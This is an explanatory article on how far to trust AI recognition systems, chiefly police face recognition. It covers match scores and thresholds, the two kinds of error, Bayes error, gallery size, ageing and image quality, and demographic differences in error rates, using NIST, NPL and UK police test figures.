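# How far to trust AI recognition systems, and when operators must check their results

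## What a recognition system reports and how it can be wrong

A recognition system is software that assigns an identity, a category or a transcription to a signal such as an image or a sound. Different systems match faces, read number plates, turn speech into text, look for weapons in security footage or mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Computer face recognition dates from the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at the firm Panoramic Research had people mark facial features by hand and used a computer to compare the faces. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, developers largely replaced their hand-crafted methods in the decade after 2014 with neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of labelled photographs.

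The technology is now in everyday use. London's Metropolitan Police credit live face recognition with around 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024 (Reuters, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). Every such system makes mistakes, so whoever receives a result has to decide whether to act on it at once or check it first. To decide sensibly, they need to know what the system has reported, which is often less than it appears from the screen.

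### From the camera to the officer's handset

The BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* describes a demonstration of facial recognition at a police deployment in Walthamstow. Officers had added a photograph of the BBC correspondent Sonja Jessup to their system before she arrived. The day's watchlist held 16,000 names. The officers' handsets bleeped before she reached the police van or noticed the sign about the cameras.

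In face recognition software, a detector first finds the face in the camera image, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often only 112 pixels on a side. At that size, individual hairs and skin pores disappear. A neural network then converts the pixels into a list of numbers called the template. Engineers call the new image the probe and the stored set of faces the gallery, or in police work the watchlist. Finally, the comparator treats the probe's template and a stored one as points in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or angle between them. It outputs a similarity score, which is higher when the templates are closer together.

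Jessup's score was 0.7. The police had set a threshold of 0.64, below which they treat a comparison as unreliable and delete the captured image, so her result became an alert. Two pictures came up side by side on the handsets, and from there the decision belonged to the officers. (The 0.7 did not mean a 70 percent chance that the pictures matched; Microsoft gives customers the same warning about the scores from its own face software.)

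An alert therefore means only that two pictures resemble each other by more than a set amount. The name beside the watchlist photograph comes from whoever labelled it, and the reason for stopping the person comes from police files. If either is wrong, even a perfect comparison will send an officer to the wrong person.

Searches after a crime work differently. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, describes how forces compare an image from a doorbell, phone or street camera with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The search produces a candidate list, a ranking of similar faces. According to the guide, a trained operator reviews the most similar faces and passes any apparent match to an investigator for further checks. The National Academies describe such searches as running without a threshold, which means that the software returns a fixed number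 of candidates whether or not the person is in the database, so getting candidates back is no evidence that the person is among them.

A recognition system also does not always rank the right face first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, compared a badly blurred photograph with 12 million others. The National Academies report that all but one of the algorithms in one test failed to find the true match, though two partly succeeded, ranking it 16th and 42nd. Ranking it 16th out of 12 million is remarkable for an investigator with no other lead, but it still places fifteen wrong people above the right one.

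### Verification, identification and classification

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that tests whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it checks whether the face in front of it belongs to its owner, and an airport gate does it when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph.

Identification is a one-to-many search. An office door that opens for any enrolled employee has to compare each arrival with the whole staff list, and the correct result may be that the person matches nobody. People with no entry in the database are the main source of false matches. They can also outnumber the people who have one, as in the National Academies' example of a casino that checks visitors against a database of card cheats.

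Classification assigns a category, such as a customer's estimated age, without identifying the person. Detection locates something, as when a camera draws a box around each face before taking a picture, or software marks a tumour or gun. Detection software has no gallery, but it may still use a score and a threshold.

Mixing up these tasks leads people to cite the wrong evidence. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, found that commercial programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Many people have since quoted its results as error rates for face recognition. The National Academies object that the programs classified gender and did not match identities. Error rates in face searches also differ between demographic groups, but those differences can't be inferred from a gender classifier's mistakes.

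### Two errors and one misleading percentage

A false positive is a reported match or detection that is wrong. A false negative is a true match or object that the system fails to report. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist, an unrealistically large share chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **On the watchlist (50)** | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives |
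| **Not on the watchlist (950)** | 45 false positives | 905 true negatives |

The system has sorted 950 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 95 percent. A rival product that finds only 10 of the 50 people the police are looking for, and wrongly flags 10 of the others, has the same accuracy. A passer-by is less than a quarter as likely to be wrongly flagged by the rival, but the rival is close to useless to the police. Even a system with its camera unplugged would score 95 percent, because it would flag nobody and so be correct about the 950 people the police are not looking for.

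This is why specialists report the errors separately. The FedID community's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a guide for policymakers by people who build, test and run identity systems for US agencies, rejects any single number for accuracy and adds that one error rate without the other gives no insight. British police use two rates, defined in the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022). The true recognition rate is the share of passing watchlist members for whom the system correctly raises an alert. The false alert rate is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of people who pass. By these definitions, the system in the table has a true recognition rate of 90 percent and a false alert rate of 4.5 percent. The rival's rates are 20 percent and 1 percent, which clearly distinguishes the two systems.

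Whether a false positive or a false negative matters more depends on the use. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both. At a bank, a false positive lets an impostor into someone's account. At a ride-share company that checks drivers' faces, a false negative keeps a legitimate driver from working. In a shop that watches for known thieves, a false positive can lead to a customer's arrest. In a search for a missing person, a false negative means that the police overlook footage of that person. Lowering the threshold produces more alerts, both correct and false.

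When the software returns a list of candidate faces, errors in the final result depend on both the software and the reviewer. If the correct face is on the list but the reviewer misses it, the result is a false negative even though the search succeeded. A false positive requires the reviewer to pick the wrong face. Tests of the software alone don't measure either reviewer mistake.

Errors look different in other systems. A transcription program can insert a sentence that nobody spoke, which is a kind of false positive, or drop the word "not", which is a false negative that reverses the sentence's meaning. No one can count the words that were neither spoken nor transcribed, so transcription has no equivalent of the table's bottom right cell or accuracy figure. A scan reader that misses a tumour produces a false negative, and the patient goes home reassured. A camera that reports a gun when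 a student is carrying a bag produces a false positive, and armed police may arrive before anyone has looked at the picture.

General-purpose AI models that read images can report something that isn't there and miss what is there in the same answer. A model makes both errors if a walker photographs hemlock, which is poisonous, and it identifies the plant as cow parsley. The answer is often a fluent sentence, with no score and no second picture for comparison.

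### Trust that fits the system

Engineers say a system has good score calibration if, for example, 90 percent of the results it reports with 90 percent confidence are right. Psychologists use the term trust calibration for how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability in the case at hand. One does not guarantee the other. A scanner could display accurate percentages to a guard who accepts every result above 50 percent without checking, and an experienced officer may know which alerts to doubt even though the scores on the handset don't match how often its results are right.

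Research on misplaced trust began with much simpler machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They blamed disuse mostly on false alarms, and many of those on designers who had weighed false alarms against missed detections without considering how rare the condition to be detected was. Similarly, over-reliance on a recognition system means accepting wrong results, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

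In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See examined the reasons behind this distinction, with examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, because trust does not fully determine reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may rely on it because they doubt their own ability. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, makes over-reliance more likely.

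They advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", which is still the better aim. Persuading officers to trust face recognition more would help with the alerts they wrongly dismiss but do harm with all the others.

An operator's trust in a system can be right on average and still be wrong most of the time. If a camera works well at noon and poorly in the rain at dusk, an officer with the same middling trust at both hours relies on it too little at noon and too much at dusk. The officer's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which requires trust to follow changes in what the system can do from one situation to the next. They also accept that relying on imperfect automation can be the right policy even though some outcomes will be wrong. A single accepted error therefore does not show that an operator's trust was badly set, but a habit of accepting dusk alerts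 as readily as noon ones does.

### Who can know about the errors

To decide how far to rely on a recognition system, people need to know how it fails. That knowledge is scattered among the developer, who builds the system, the deployer, who puts it to use, and the operator, who receives its results and acts on them. In Walthamstow, the Metropolitan Police were the deployer and the officers with the handsets were operators.

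A developer can measure both kinds of error on a test collection of faces with known identities. Performance on a particular street is harder to judge from laboratory tests, and the National Academies note that developers rarely train their models on data from the place where a system will run. Even correct test figures can be misleading. Buolamwini and colleagues cite systems that made about one false match in 10,000 comparisons across a varied international population, but about 20 times as many when the test compared people of the same age group and region.

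The deployer chooses the watchlist, the position of the cameras and the threshold, often on the developer's recommendation, and can collect results from every operation. Those results don't include the people the system missed. The Metropolitan Police told the BBC of 457 arrests and seven false alerts since January 2025, but neither figure counts wanted people who walked past without an alert, because a miss leaves no record. To estimate misses, a force has to test the system on people it knows should trigger an alert. In the method the College of Policing describes, police put officers and staff on a special "Blue Watchlist", send them through the crowd and count how often the system picks them out.

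Although operators know the least about the system as a whole, they can learn the most about an individual case by studying both pictures, noticing problems such as glare that has washed out half a face, and speaking to the person. Police records distinguish a false alert, which an operator rejects by looking, from a confirmed false alert, which officers establish after stopping someone. Only confirmed false alerts have been tested against anything beyond the pictures. If an operator wrongly dismisses a true match, the wanted person is not stopped and the alert is logged as false, so the operator's under-reliance on the system appears in the statistics as a software error.

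## Why the error rate cannot be brought to zero

In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist who works on NIST's tests, asked whether face recognition was now a solved problem. He answered that a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new image has few quality problems and nobody has manipulated it. Even then, he allowed for exceptions such as twins and partly covered faces.

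Users often can't meet those conditions. Police can't control the angle of a burglar's face to a doorbell camera, and border agencies have to identify travellers who have aged since their photos were taken. Software handles more of these problems each year, but some of the remaining errors have causes outside the software.

### Strangers who look alike

Face matching relies on two photographs of one person scoring higher than photographs of two different people, which doesn't always happen. Grother's slides include two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm gave them such a low score that 48 percent of pairs of different people would have scored at least as high. A 2024 algorithm matched the same two pictures strongly, so the photographs contained enough information for a match, and the older algorithm failed to use it.

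Statisticians have a name for the part of the error that no software can remove. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any method can reach on the given input. Imagine someone who knows, for every possible input, exactly how probable a match is. Their best policy is to pick the likelier answer each time, and they will still be wrong whenever the less likely answer happens to be true. The Bayes error is the average of that smaller probability over all inputs *x*:

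Bayes error = average of min[ P(match | *x*), P(no match | *x*) ]

Suppose a system sees equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs of photographs, and its only input is a similarity score for each pair. Scores for different-person pairs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Scores for same-person pairs follow the same curve centred on 4, written N(4,1). The curves cross at a score of 2, which is the best threshold. About 2.3 percent of different-person pairs score above it and the same share of same-person pairs score below it, so the Bayes error is about 2.3 percent.

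Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false positives to 0.13 percent, but false negatives rise to 15.9 percent and the overall error rate to 8 percent. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and no rule applied to the same scores can bring the overall error rate below 2.3 percent. Even a score of 3, well within the range of true matches, comes from two different people about 1.8 percent of the time. That figure would be much higher if true matches were rare, as they are in most searches.

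A better neural network can move the curves apart. With their centres six standard deviations apart instead of four, each error at the midpoint falls to 0.13 percent, and with eight, to 0.003 percent. The network can do this only if the photographs hold information that the old scores left out, and with identical twins they may hold very little. By Grother's figures, 0.7 percent of people in the United States are identical twins. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows two leading algorithms making false matches between siblings at scores that fewer than about one in two million comparisons of different people would reach. It also reports that twins do not cause false positives in iris recognition. The limit therefore lies in the face photograph, and a system that also uses the iris has a lower Bayes error.

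Twins are the extreme case, but algorithms also struggle to tell other people apart. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that the best algorithms, searching among 12 million people, ranked the right person first in all but a few tenths of a percent of cases. For at least 5 percent of images, however, the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

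That overlap leads to missed matches when a system has to work without a reviewer. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) limited the false positive identification rate, so that only one in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery could return a match. At that limit, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people who were in the gallery, and the other leading algorithms they compared missed more than 8 percent. In these cases the right face was often at the top of the list, but its score fell below the threshold, which the researchers had to set high enough to exclude lookalikes.

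### What the camera did not record

Blur and low resolution can make pictures of different faces identical. For example, a program may shrink a photograph by averaging each block of four pixels. A block with brightness values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes a single pixel of 25, and so does a block of four 25s. Nobody who has only the small picture can tell which block the pixel came from.

Enhancement software can turn a blurred face into a sharp one, but it bases the added detail on what other faces usually look like. The result may resemble the person in front of the camera, or someone else whose face would have produced the same blur. Processing an image can never lower the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any method could achieve in deciding whose face the image shows. A second photograph or more frames of video can lower it, because they add information that the first image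 lacked.

Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work, bounded by factors such as lighting, expression, blur and the angle of the head. One of his slides sets the limit at 5 degrees for turning the head or tilting it up or down. The best algorithms often succeed far outside the envelope, but users can't count on success there. For example, the algorithms matched a photograph of Grother in full profile to his 2004 portrait, which was stored among those of 12 million other people.

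Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that faces only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for pairs of different people, and that both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping such images out of the neural network. An operator who gets a match from a tiny, grainy face therefore has more reason to doubt it than the score suggests.

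A low score is also hard to interpret, so it does not clear a suspect whose photograph fails to match. NIST notes that developers do not build face recognition algorithms to rule people out, because two different faces and two bad pictures of one face can score equally low.

Some errors are unavoidable because the camera never recorded the detail the software needs. Many cameras store only 256 levels of brightness, and in poor light they can underexpose dark skin so badly that facial detail is lost. This is one source of the differences in error rates between demographic groups. Better lighting or a better camera can prevent the loss, but software can't recover the detail afterwards. Similarly, if mud covers the last letter of a number plate, a program can only guess the letter from those that are common in that position.

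### Wrong labels

Testers count errors by comparing an algorithm's results with recorded answers, and some of those answers are wrong. When NIST's staff inspected the misses in the 2019 test, they found aged and injured faces, but also pictures of objects that weren't faces, profile views in a test meant for frontal portraits, and photographs labeled with the wrong person's identity through clerical error. They then recalculated the results without the images that did not belong. In a search of 12 million people with one recent photograph each, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had failed to put the right person first in 0.31 percent of cases. The recalculated figure was 0.13 percent, so more than half of the apparent misses had come from faults in the test collection.

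Label errors also create false positives. If police have recorded one man under two names, a search with his photograph can find him under the second name, and the test will count that correct match as false. Grother and colleagues found that such records, along with twins and lookalikes, caused some of the false positives that remained at high thresholds. Their test ran 331,201 searches for people supposedly absent from the gallery, so a false positive identification rate of one in 1,000 amounts to about 331 searches. A few hundred duplicate records could therefore produce that rate even if the algorithm made no mistakes.

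Labelling mistakes in training data do lasting harm. A network trained on photographs of one woman filed under two names is taught to treat her as two people. Developers do clean their data, but to find a wrong label they need a more reliable source to check it against, and there may not be one. For example, two radiologists can disagree about whether a faint shadow is a tumour. Unless a later biopsy settles the question, the software's measured error rate depends partly on whose opinion is counted as correct.

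### Conditions that change after the test

A measured error rate applies only to the kind of images tested. NIST's most quoted figure, a miss rate close to 0.1 percent in a gallery of 12 million, comes from good portraits, mostly police mugshots of cooperative people taken with an attendant present. In 2021 Grother and colleagues also tested algorithms on photographs from kiosks resembling cash machines, which were not originally intended for automated face recognition. Travellers looked down or stood partly out of the frame, so that part of the face was cut off. Error rates were often above 20 percent, even for the more accurate algorithms.

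Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop or test a system and the data it processes in use. Systems rarely adapt to this difference on their own. NIST, for example, describes installed face recognition software as fixed until somebody upgrades it.

The error rate of classification software can rise even more. A shop may use age estimation to sell cigarettes without an identification check to customers who appear to be at least 25. The 2024 slides by Grother and colleagues give results for one such program on 17-year-old boys. It wrongly judged 0.3 percent of the Eastern Europeans to be 25 or over in photographs from official applications, and 12 percent in photographs taken at a border. For East Africans, the rate rose from 2 to 43 percent. A shopkeeper who bought the program because of its results on application photographs would have been badly misled about how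 often it would make this error at the till.

Conditions can also change even when the camera stays the same, because the people in the gallery get older. For their 2021 test, Grother and colleagues enrolled early photographs of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. With every algorithm, the passage of time increased misses far more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people did. The best algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. Children are harder to match as they age. A slide from 2024 on photographs taken ten years apart gives miss rates of 15.5 percent for females and 22.3 percent for males, apparently for people first photographed as teenagers. Passport offices deal with ageing by requiring a new photograph every few years, but police forces have no regular way to get new photographs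 of the people on their watchlists.

### More comparisons, more false matches

Even if only one in a million comparisons between different people produces a false match, errors add up when a system makes millions of comparisons. When someone who is not in the gallery walks past the camera, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the size of the gallery and *p* is the false match rate per comparison.

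| People in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

Apple claims that a stranger has a one in a million chance of unlocking a phone with Face ID, which compares the stranger's face with that of a single owner. The same error rate per comparison would make a national search useless. It would be too high even for the Metropolitan Police's watchlist of 16,000 names, because about one innocent passer-by in 63 would set off an alert. The force reported only seven false alerts over many months, so its system must have a far lower error rate.

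The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but those within a search are not, because they all use the same probe. A blurred or very ordinary face may resemble hundreds of people in the gallery, while a distinctive one may resemble nobody. In an extreme case, an average of ten false matches per search could mean 1,000 false matches in one search out of 100 and none in the other 99. The chance of at least one false match in a search would then be 1 percent, instead of the nearly 100 percent the formula gives.

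The figures from Buolamwini and colleagues suggest that a gallery of young men from one city will give another young man from that city more false matches than a test on a varied population predicts. Grother and colleagues note that some algorithms adjust their scores as the gallery grows, to keep false positives from growing with it. Multiplying a one-to-one error rate by the size of the gallery therefore gives a rough estimate at best, and a deployer needs results from searches of a gallery like its own.

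The formula does show how accurate each comparison must be in a large search. In the 2021 test, the two best algorithms could limit false positives to about one search in 400 before misses began to rise steeply. Grother and colleagues calculated that, with 12 million people in the gallery, this rate corresponds to about one false match in five billion comparisons. They warn that the calculation is strictly valid only for software that compares the probe with every face separately.

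### Errors in transcripts and fingerprints

Most of these causes also affect speech transcription. Suppose a doctor dictates a dose over a bad phone line and the recording fits "fifteen" and "fifty" equally well. If doctors prescribe 15 milligrams of that drug three times as often as 50, the best possible guess is "fifteen", and it will be wrong one time in four. The Bayes error for such recordings is therefore 25 percent. A program can do better only with more information, such as the patient's last prescription. It could also avoid the error by leaving a gap, but the doctor would then have to fill it in.

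Invented text has a related cause. Many transcription programs write one word at a time, choosing each for how well it fits both the sound and the words before it. During a long pause, or under the noise of a passing lorry, the sound gives little guidance, so the program may continue with a phrase that often followed similar words in its training data. Bad labels make this more likely. If some of the training data came from films with captions over silent scenes, the program has been trained to write words where nobody speaks. The invented sentence is usually grammatical and fits the subject, so a reader has little reason to suspect it.

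Small error rates add up over many segments of audio, as they do in searches of a large gallery. Suppose, for illustration, that a program invents a phrase in one of every 1,000 half-minute segments. An hour-long appointment has 120 segments, so it has an 11 percent chance of at least one invention if the segments are independent. A clinic that records 50 such hours a week should expect about six inventions. They will probably cluster in recordings with long silences or background noise, leaving many transcripts clean and a few with several inventions. Someone who checks a few clean ones could easily conclude that the program never invents anything.

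Fingerprint search still misses some matches, even though fingerprints are among the body's most distinctive features and the error can become very small when the input is good. *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*, published by Biometric Update in November 2025, reports on a NIST test that searched prints of both index fingers against 1.6 million images. The algorithm from the French company Idemia missed 0.03 percent of true matches, or three in every 10,000, at a false positive identification rate of no more than one in 1,000. Idemia estimates a five- to tenfold improvement since NIST's 2012 test.

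### Will progress make the point obsolete?

Face recognition has improved so quickly that it is reasonable to ask whether the remaining errors will matter for long. NIST's 2019 report put error rates at roughly a hundredth of their 2010 level. The 2024 slides show the miss rate of Rank One Computing, an American developer, falling from 31 percent to under 0.3 percent between 2018 and 2023, in a gallery of 1.6 million and with false alarms held at 1 percent. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gave NEC's miss rate as 0.15 percent at a false positive identification rate of one in 1,000. If the photographs were comparable with the mugshots of 2021, the best miss rate at that false positive rate had fallen at least twentyfold in three years.

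At the error rates in the NEC result, a million searches for people in the gallery would miss 1,500 of them, and a million searches for people not in it would return false matches for 1,000. ID Tech Wire took the result to mean that the system identified people correctly 99.85 percent of the time, but that figure leaves out the false matches.

The rate is still falling. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it made over 40 percent fewer errors in NIST's test on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry did, though the release gives no error rate. Five more annual cuts of 40 percent would leave about 8 percent of today's errors, but there is no reason to expect steady cuts once most of the remaining errors come from twins, missing detail and wrong labels.

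Grother's 2026 talk is the most recent account from NIST itself, and suggests where progress is slowing. He searched a gallery of 12 million for his own 2004 portrait, using other photographs of himself. Ten algorithms could handle deep shadow and extreme angles, but three photographs still caused problems. One did not return the portrait in the top 50 results, a second did so with only one algorithm, in 15th place, and a third returned it first but with a weak score. Grother and colleagues had listed the same three outcomes in 2024. A few photographs of one man prove little, but Grother lists similar problems remaining across the whole field: very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

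Few users have the best algorithm. More than 350 algorithms have gone through NIST's one-to-one test. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the one ranked 112th on border photographs in early 2026 missed 1.08 percent of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk, but buyers of new ones tend to use them on harder cases. In 2019 NIST suggested that police could return to unsolved cases in which earlier searches had found nobody, and those cases often have the worst pictures. An investigator's error rate can therefore stay high even as benchmark scores improve.

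The software is often better than people, but that is a weaker claim than saying it makes no errors, and the two are easy to confuse. No person could search 12 million portraits, and Grother and colleagues call human performance at comparing faces "variable and poor". They cite a 2018 study in which trained forensic examiners did no better as a group than people with a natural talent for faces, and individuals within each group differed widely.

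But the same slides include the case of Nijeer Parks, whom police in New Jersey wrongly arrested after a face search. NIST placed his photograph in a gallery of 12 million and searched with the picture of the real suspect. Five algorithms ranked Parks first. The match scores were weak, and a high enough threshold would have suppressed them, but investigators usually search without a threshold.

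## Measuring the error rate and setting the threshold

A threshold high enough to keep Nijeer Parks off the candidate list would also have hidden true matches in other cases. To choose a threshold sensibly, a deployer needs to know how often the system makes each error at each setting, with its own cameras and its own gallery. Finding out takes a test, in this order:

1. Define the use and the harm that each error would do.
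2. Collect test data from the real setting, with known answers.
3. Run the system on the data at several thresholds.
4. Report both error rates, with their margins of error, overall and by group.
5. Choose a threshold.
6. Repeat the test when the software or the conditions change.

Much of the public evidence on how this works for British police comes from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, which has tested several face recognition systems for them.

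### Whom each error harms

With a live camera, a false alert may lead an officer to stop an innocent passer-by. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions a less obvious victim, the person on the watchlist whom the police have wrongly logged as present. In a search after a crime, a false match harms somebody whose custody photograph resembles the probe image and who may become a suspect. It does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image.

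The deployer should set the highest acceptable rate for each type of error before the test, so that nobody can choose limits to justify the result. For live cameras, the College of Policing suggests that in most operations fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist should set off an alert. A force also needs a limit on misses, because a system that never raised an alert would meet the first limit.

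### Why a benchmark score does not transfer

A published score is no substitute for collecting data, because one algorithm can score very differently on different images. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that Idemia's latest algorithm missed 0.13 percent of true matches when NIST compared visa photographs with border photographs, 4.74 percent with pictures from kiosks, and 7.50 percent when it searched a mugshot gallery with profile views. The same algorithm ranked first on frontal mugshots and 26th on profiles, so a buyer who picks the top algorithm in one ranking may not get the best one for their own pictures.

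Thresholds transfer even less well than error rates. Essex Police once said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" so that false positive rates would be equal across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex used Corsight's system. Each developer has its own scale for similarity scores. NPL tested Corsight's system at thresholds from 35 to 70 and an Idemia algorithm at thresholds in the thousands.

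Even a test of the right software at the right threshold can give a misleading result. NPL found that Corsight's system, set to a threshold of 55, recognised 89 percent of the people on the watchlist who walked past. When Cambridge University researchers tested the system in Essex with paid actors, it recognised 50.7 percent at the same threshold.

Several features of NPL's test probably improved its figure. The watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, so nobody had aged or changed their hair. The organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and the weather was sunny throughout. These conditions are reasonable for a test of the software, but police on a winter evening won't have them. Results varied even within the test. On Oxford Street, the system recognised 84 percent of volunteers on one day in July 2022 and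 91 percent of a different group a week later.

A deployer should test the system on images from the cameras it will use, recorded at the hours it will use them, against a gallery of realistic size and age. The test data must also include people who are not in the gallery, because the deployer can't measure false positives without them. The correct answers must come from a source other than the system being tested.

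### One test, five thresholds

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the software that searches the Police National Database. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly actors and extras, with police cadets making up the rest. NPL placed a portrait of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

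It then ran 3,513 searches with other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and outdoor phone photographs, and counted how often the software found the right portrait. To measure false positives, it ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own portrait left out of the gallery, so any match was wrong.

With no threshold, the right portrait came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That result is close to perfect, but it covers only people who were in the gallery. With a threshold, the error rates for people in the gallery and for people outside it were as follows:

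| Threshold | People in the gallery whom the software missed | False positive identification rate (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds many more people with little increase in false positives, but lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one more person per 100 and makes false positives twelve times as common. Testing several thresholds takes little extra work, because the tester can run the system once at a very low threshold, save the scores and count the results at each higher threshold.

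The rates in the table are probably better than those in real investigations. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while investigators often submit stills from security cameras and doorbells. The real gallery is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, with some 19 million images according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

### What a record without errors proves

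Early in 2026 Sussex Police said that its live face recognition had been "100 percent" accurate. The claim was based on 61 alerts, all correct, from 180,000 scanned faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. This is a good record, but a system that makes mistakes could easily have produced it.

Suppose that a share *p* of all alerts is wrong in the long run. If alerts are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong ones among *n* alerts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is, by convention, the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

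(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Sussex had no errors in 61 alerts, so its upper limit is about 3/61, or 4.9 percent. A system that was wrong in nearly one alert out of 20 would still have had about a 5 percent chance of producing 61 alerts without an error.

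The rule also works in the police's favour. Sussex Police's system gave no false alerts among 180,000 faces, so the upper limit on its false alert rate is about one in 60,000 scans, far below the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000. The force could fairly say that its system rarely flags the wrong passer-by. But an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, and there is much less evidence on that.

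Essex Police has a longer record. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement of 173 alerts from 353,000 faces, with no false matches. That puts the upper limit on the share of wrong alerts at 1.7 percent. But officers intervened after only 143 of the alerts. If only those were confirmed by more than looking at the pictures, the limit is 2.1 percent.

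The rule fails when trials are not independent. In the Corsight test, volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 walks. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces and a threshold of 55, just three people set off all seven false alerts. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, presumably because she resembled somebody on the watchlist. Another ten walks by her would have added little evidence about anyone else.

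NPL dealt with this by calculating a false positive rate for each person and averaging the rates. The estimate was 0.17 percent, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be more than twice as high. At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.08 percent on the false positive rate if each walk is counted separately, but if each person is counted once, it shows only that fewer than about one person in 130 would set off a false alert in ten walks.

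A deployer can also use the rule to plan a test. To show that an error rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and to show this for each of six demographic groups, it needs that many in each group. NPL's test included 60 Black women. Even if none of them had set off a false alert, the true rate among Black women could still have been as high as 5 percent.

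### Differences between demographic groups

An average can hide a group with a much higher error rate. In the test of the Police National Database software, the overall FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 was 2.7 percent. It was 0.04 percent for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. Even the last figure is an average of two very different ones, as the breakdown by gender shows:

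| Group | Volunteers | FPIR at 0.80 | People found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Black women had by far the most false positives, and Black men had hardly any. But at a threshold of 0.90, where no group had false positives, the software missed Black men most often, although the difference between Black men and Black women fell just short of statistical significance. A threshold that removes one disparity can therefore expose another. The FPIR also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

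The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, so their true rate on such images is probably between 5 and 15 percent. The figure for white women seems to be based on a single false positive in about 1,600 searches. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. With so few errors among white women, the ratio could easily have been 50 or 200, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of this size.

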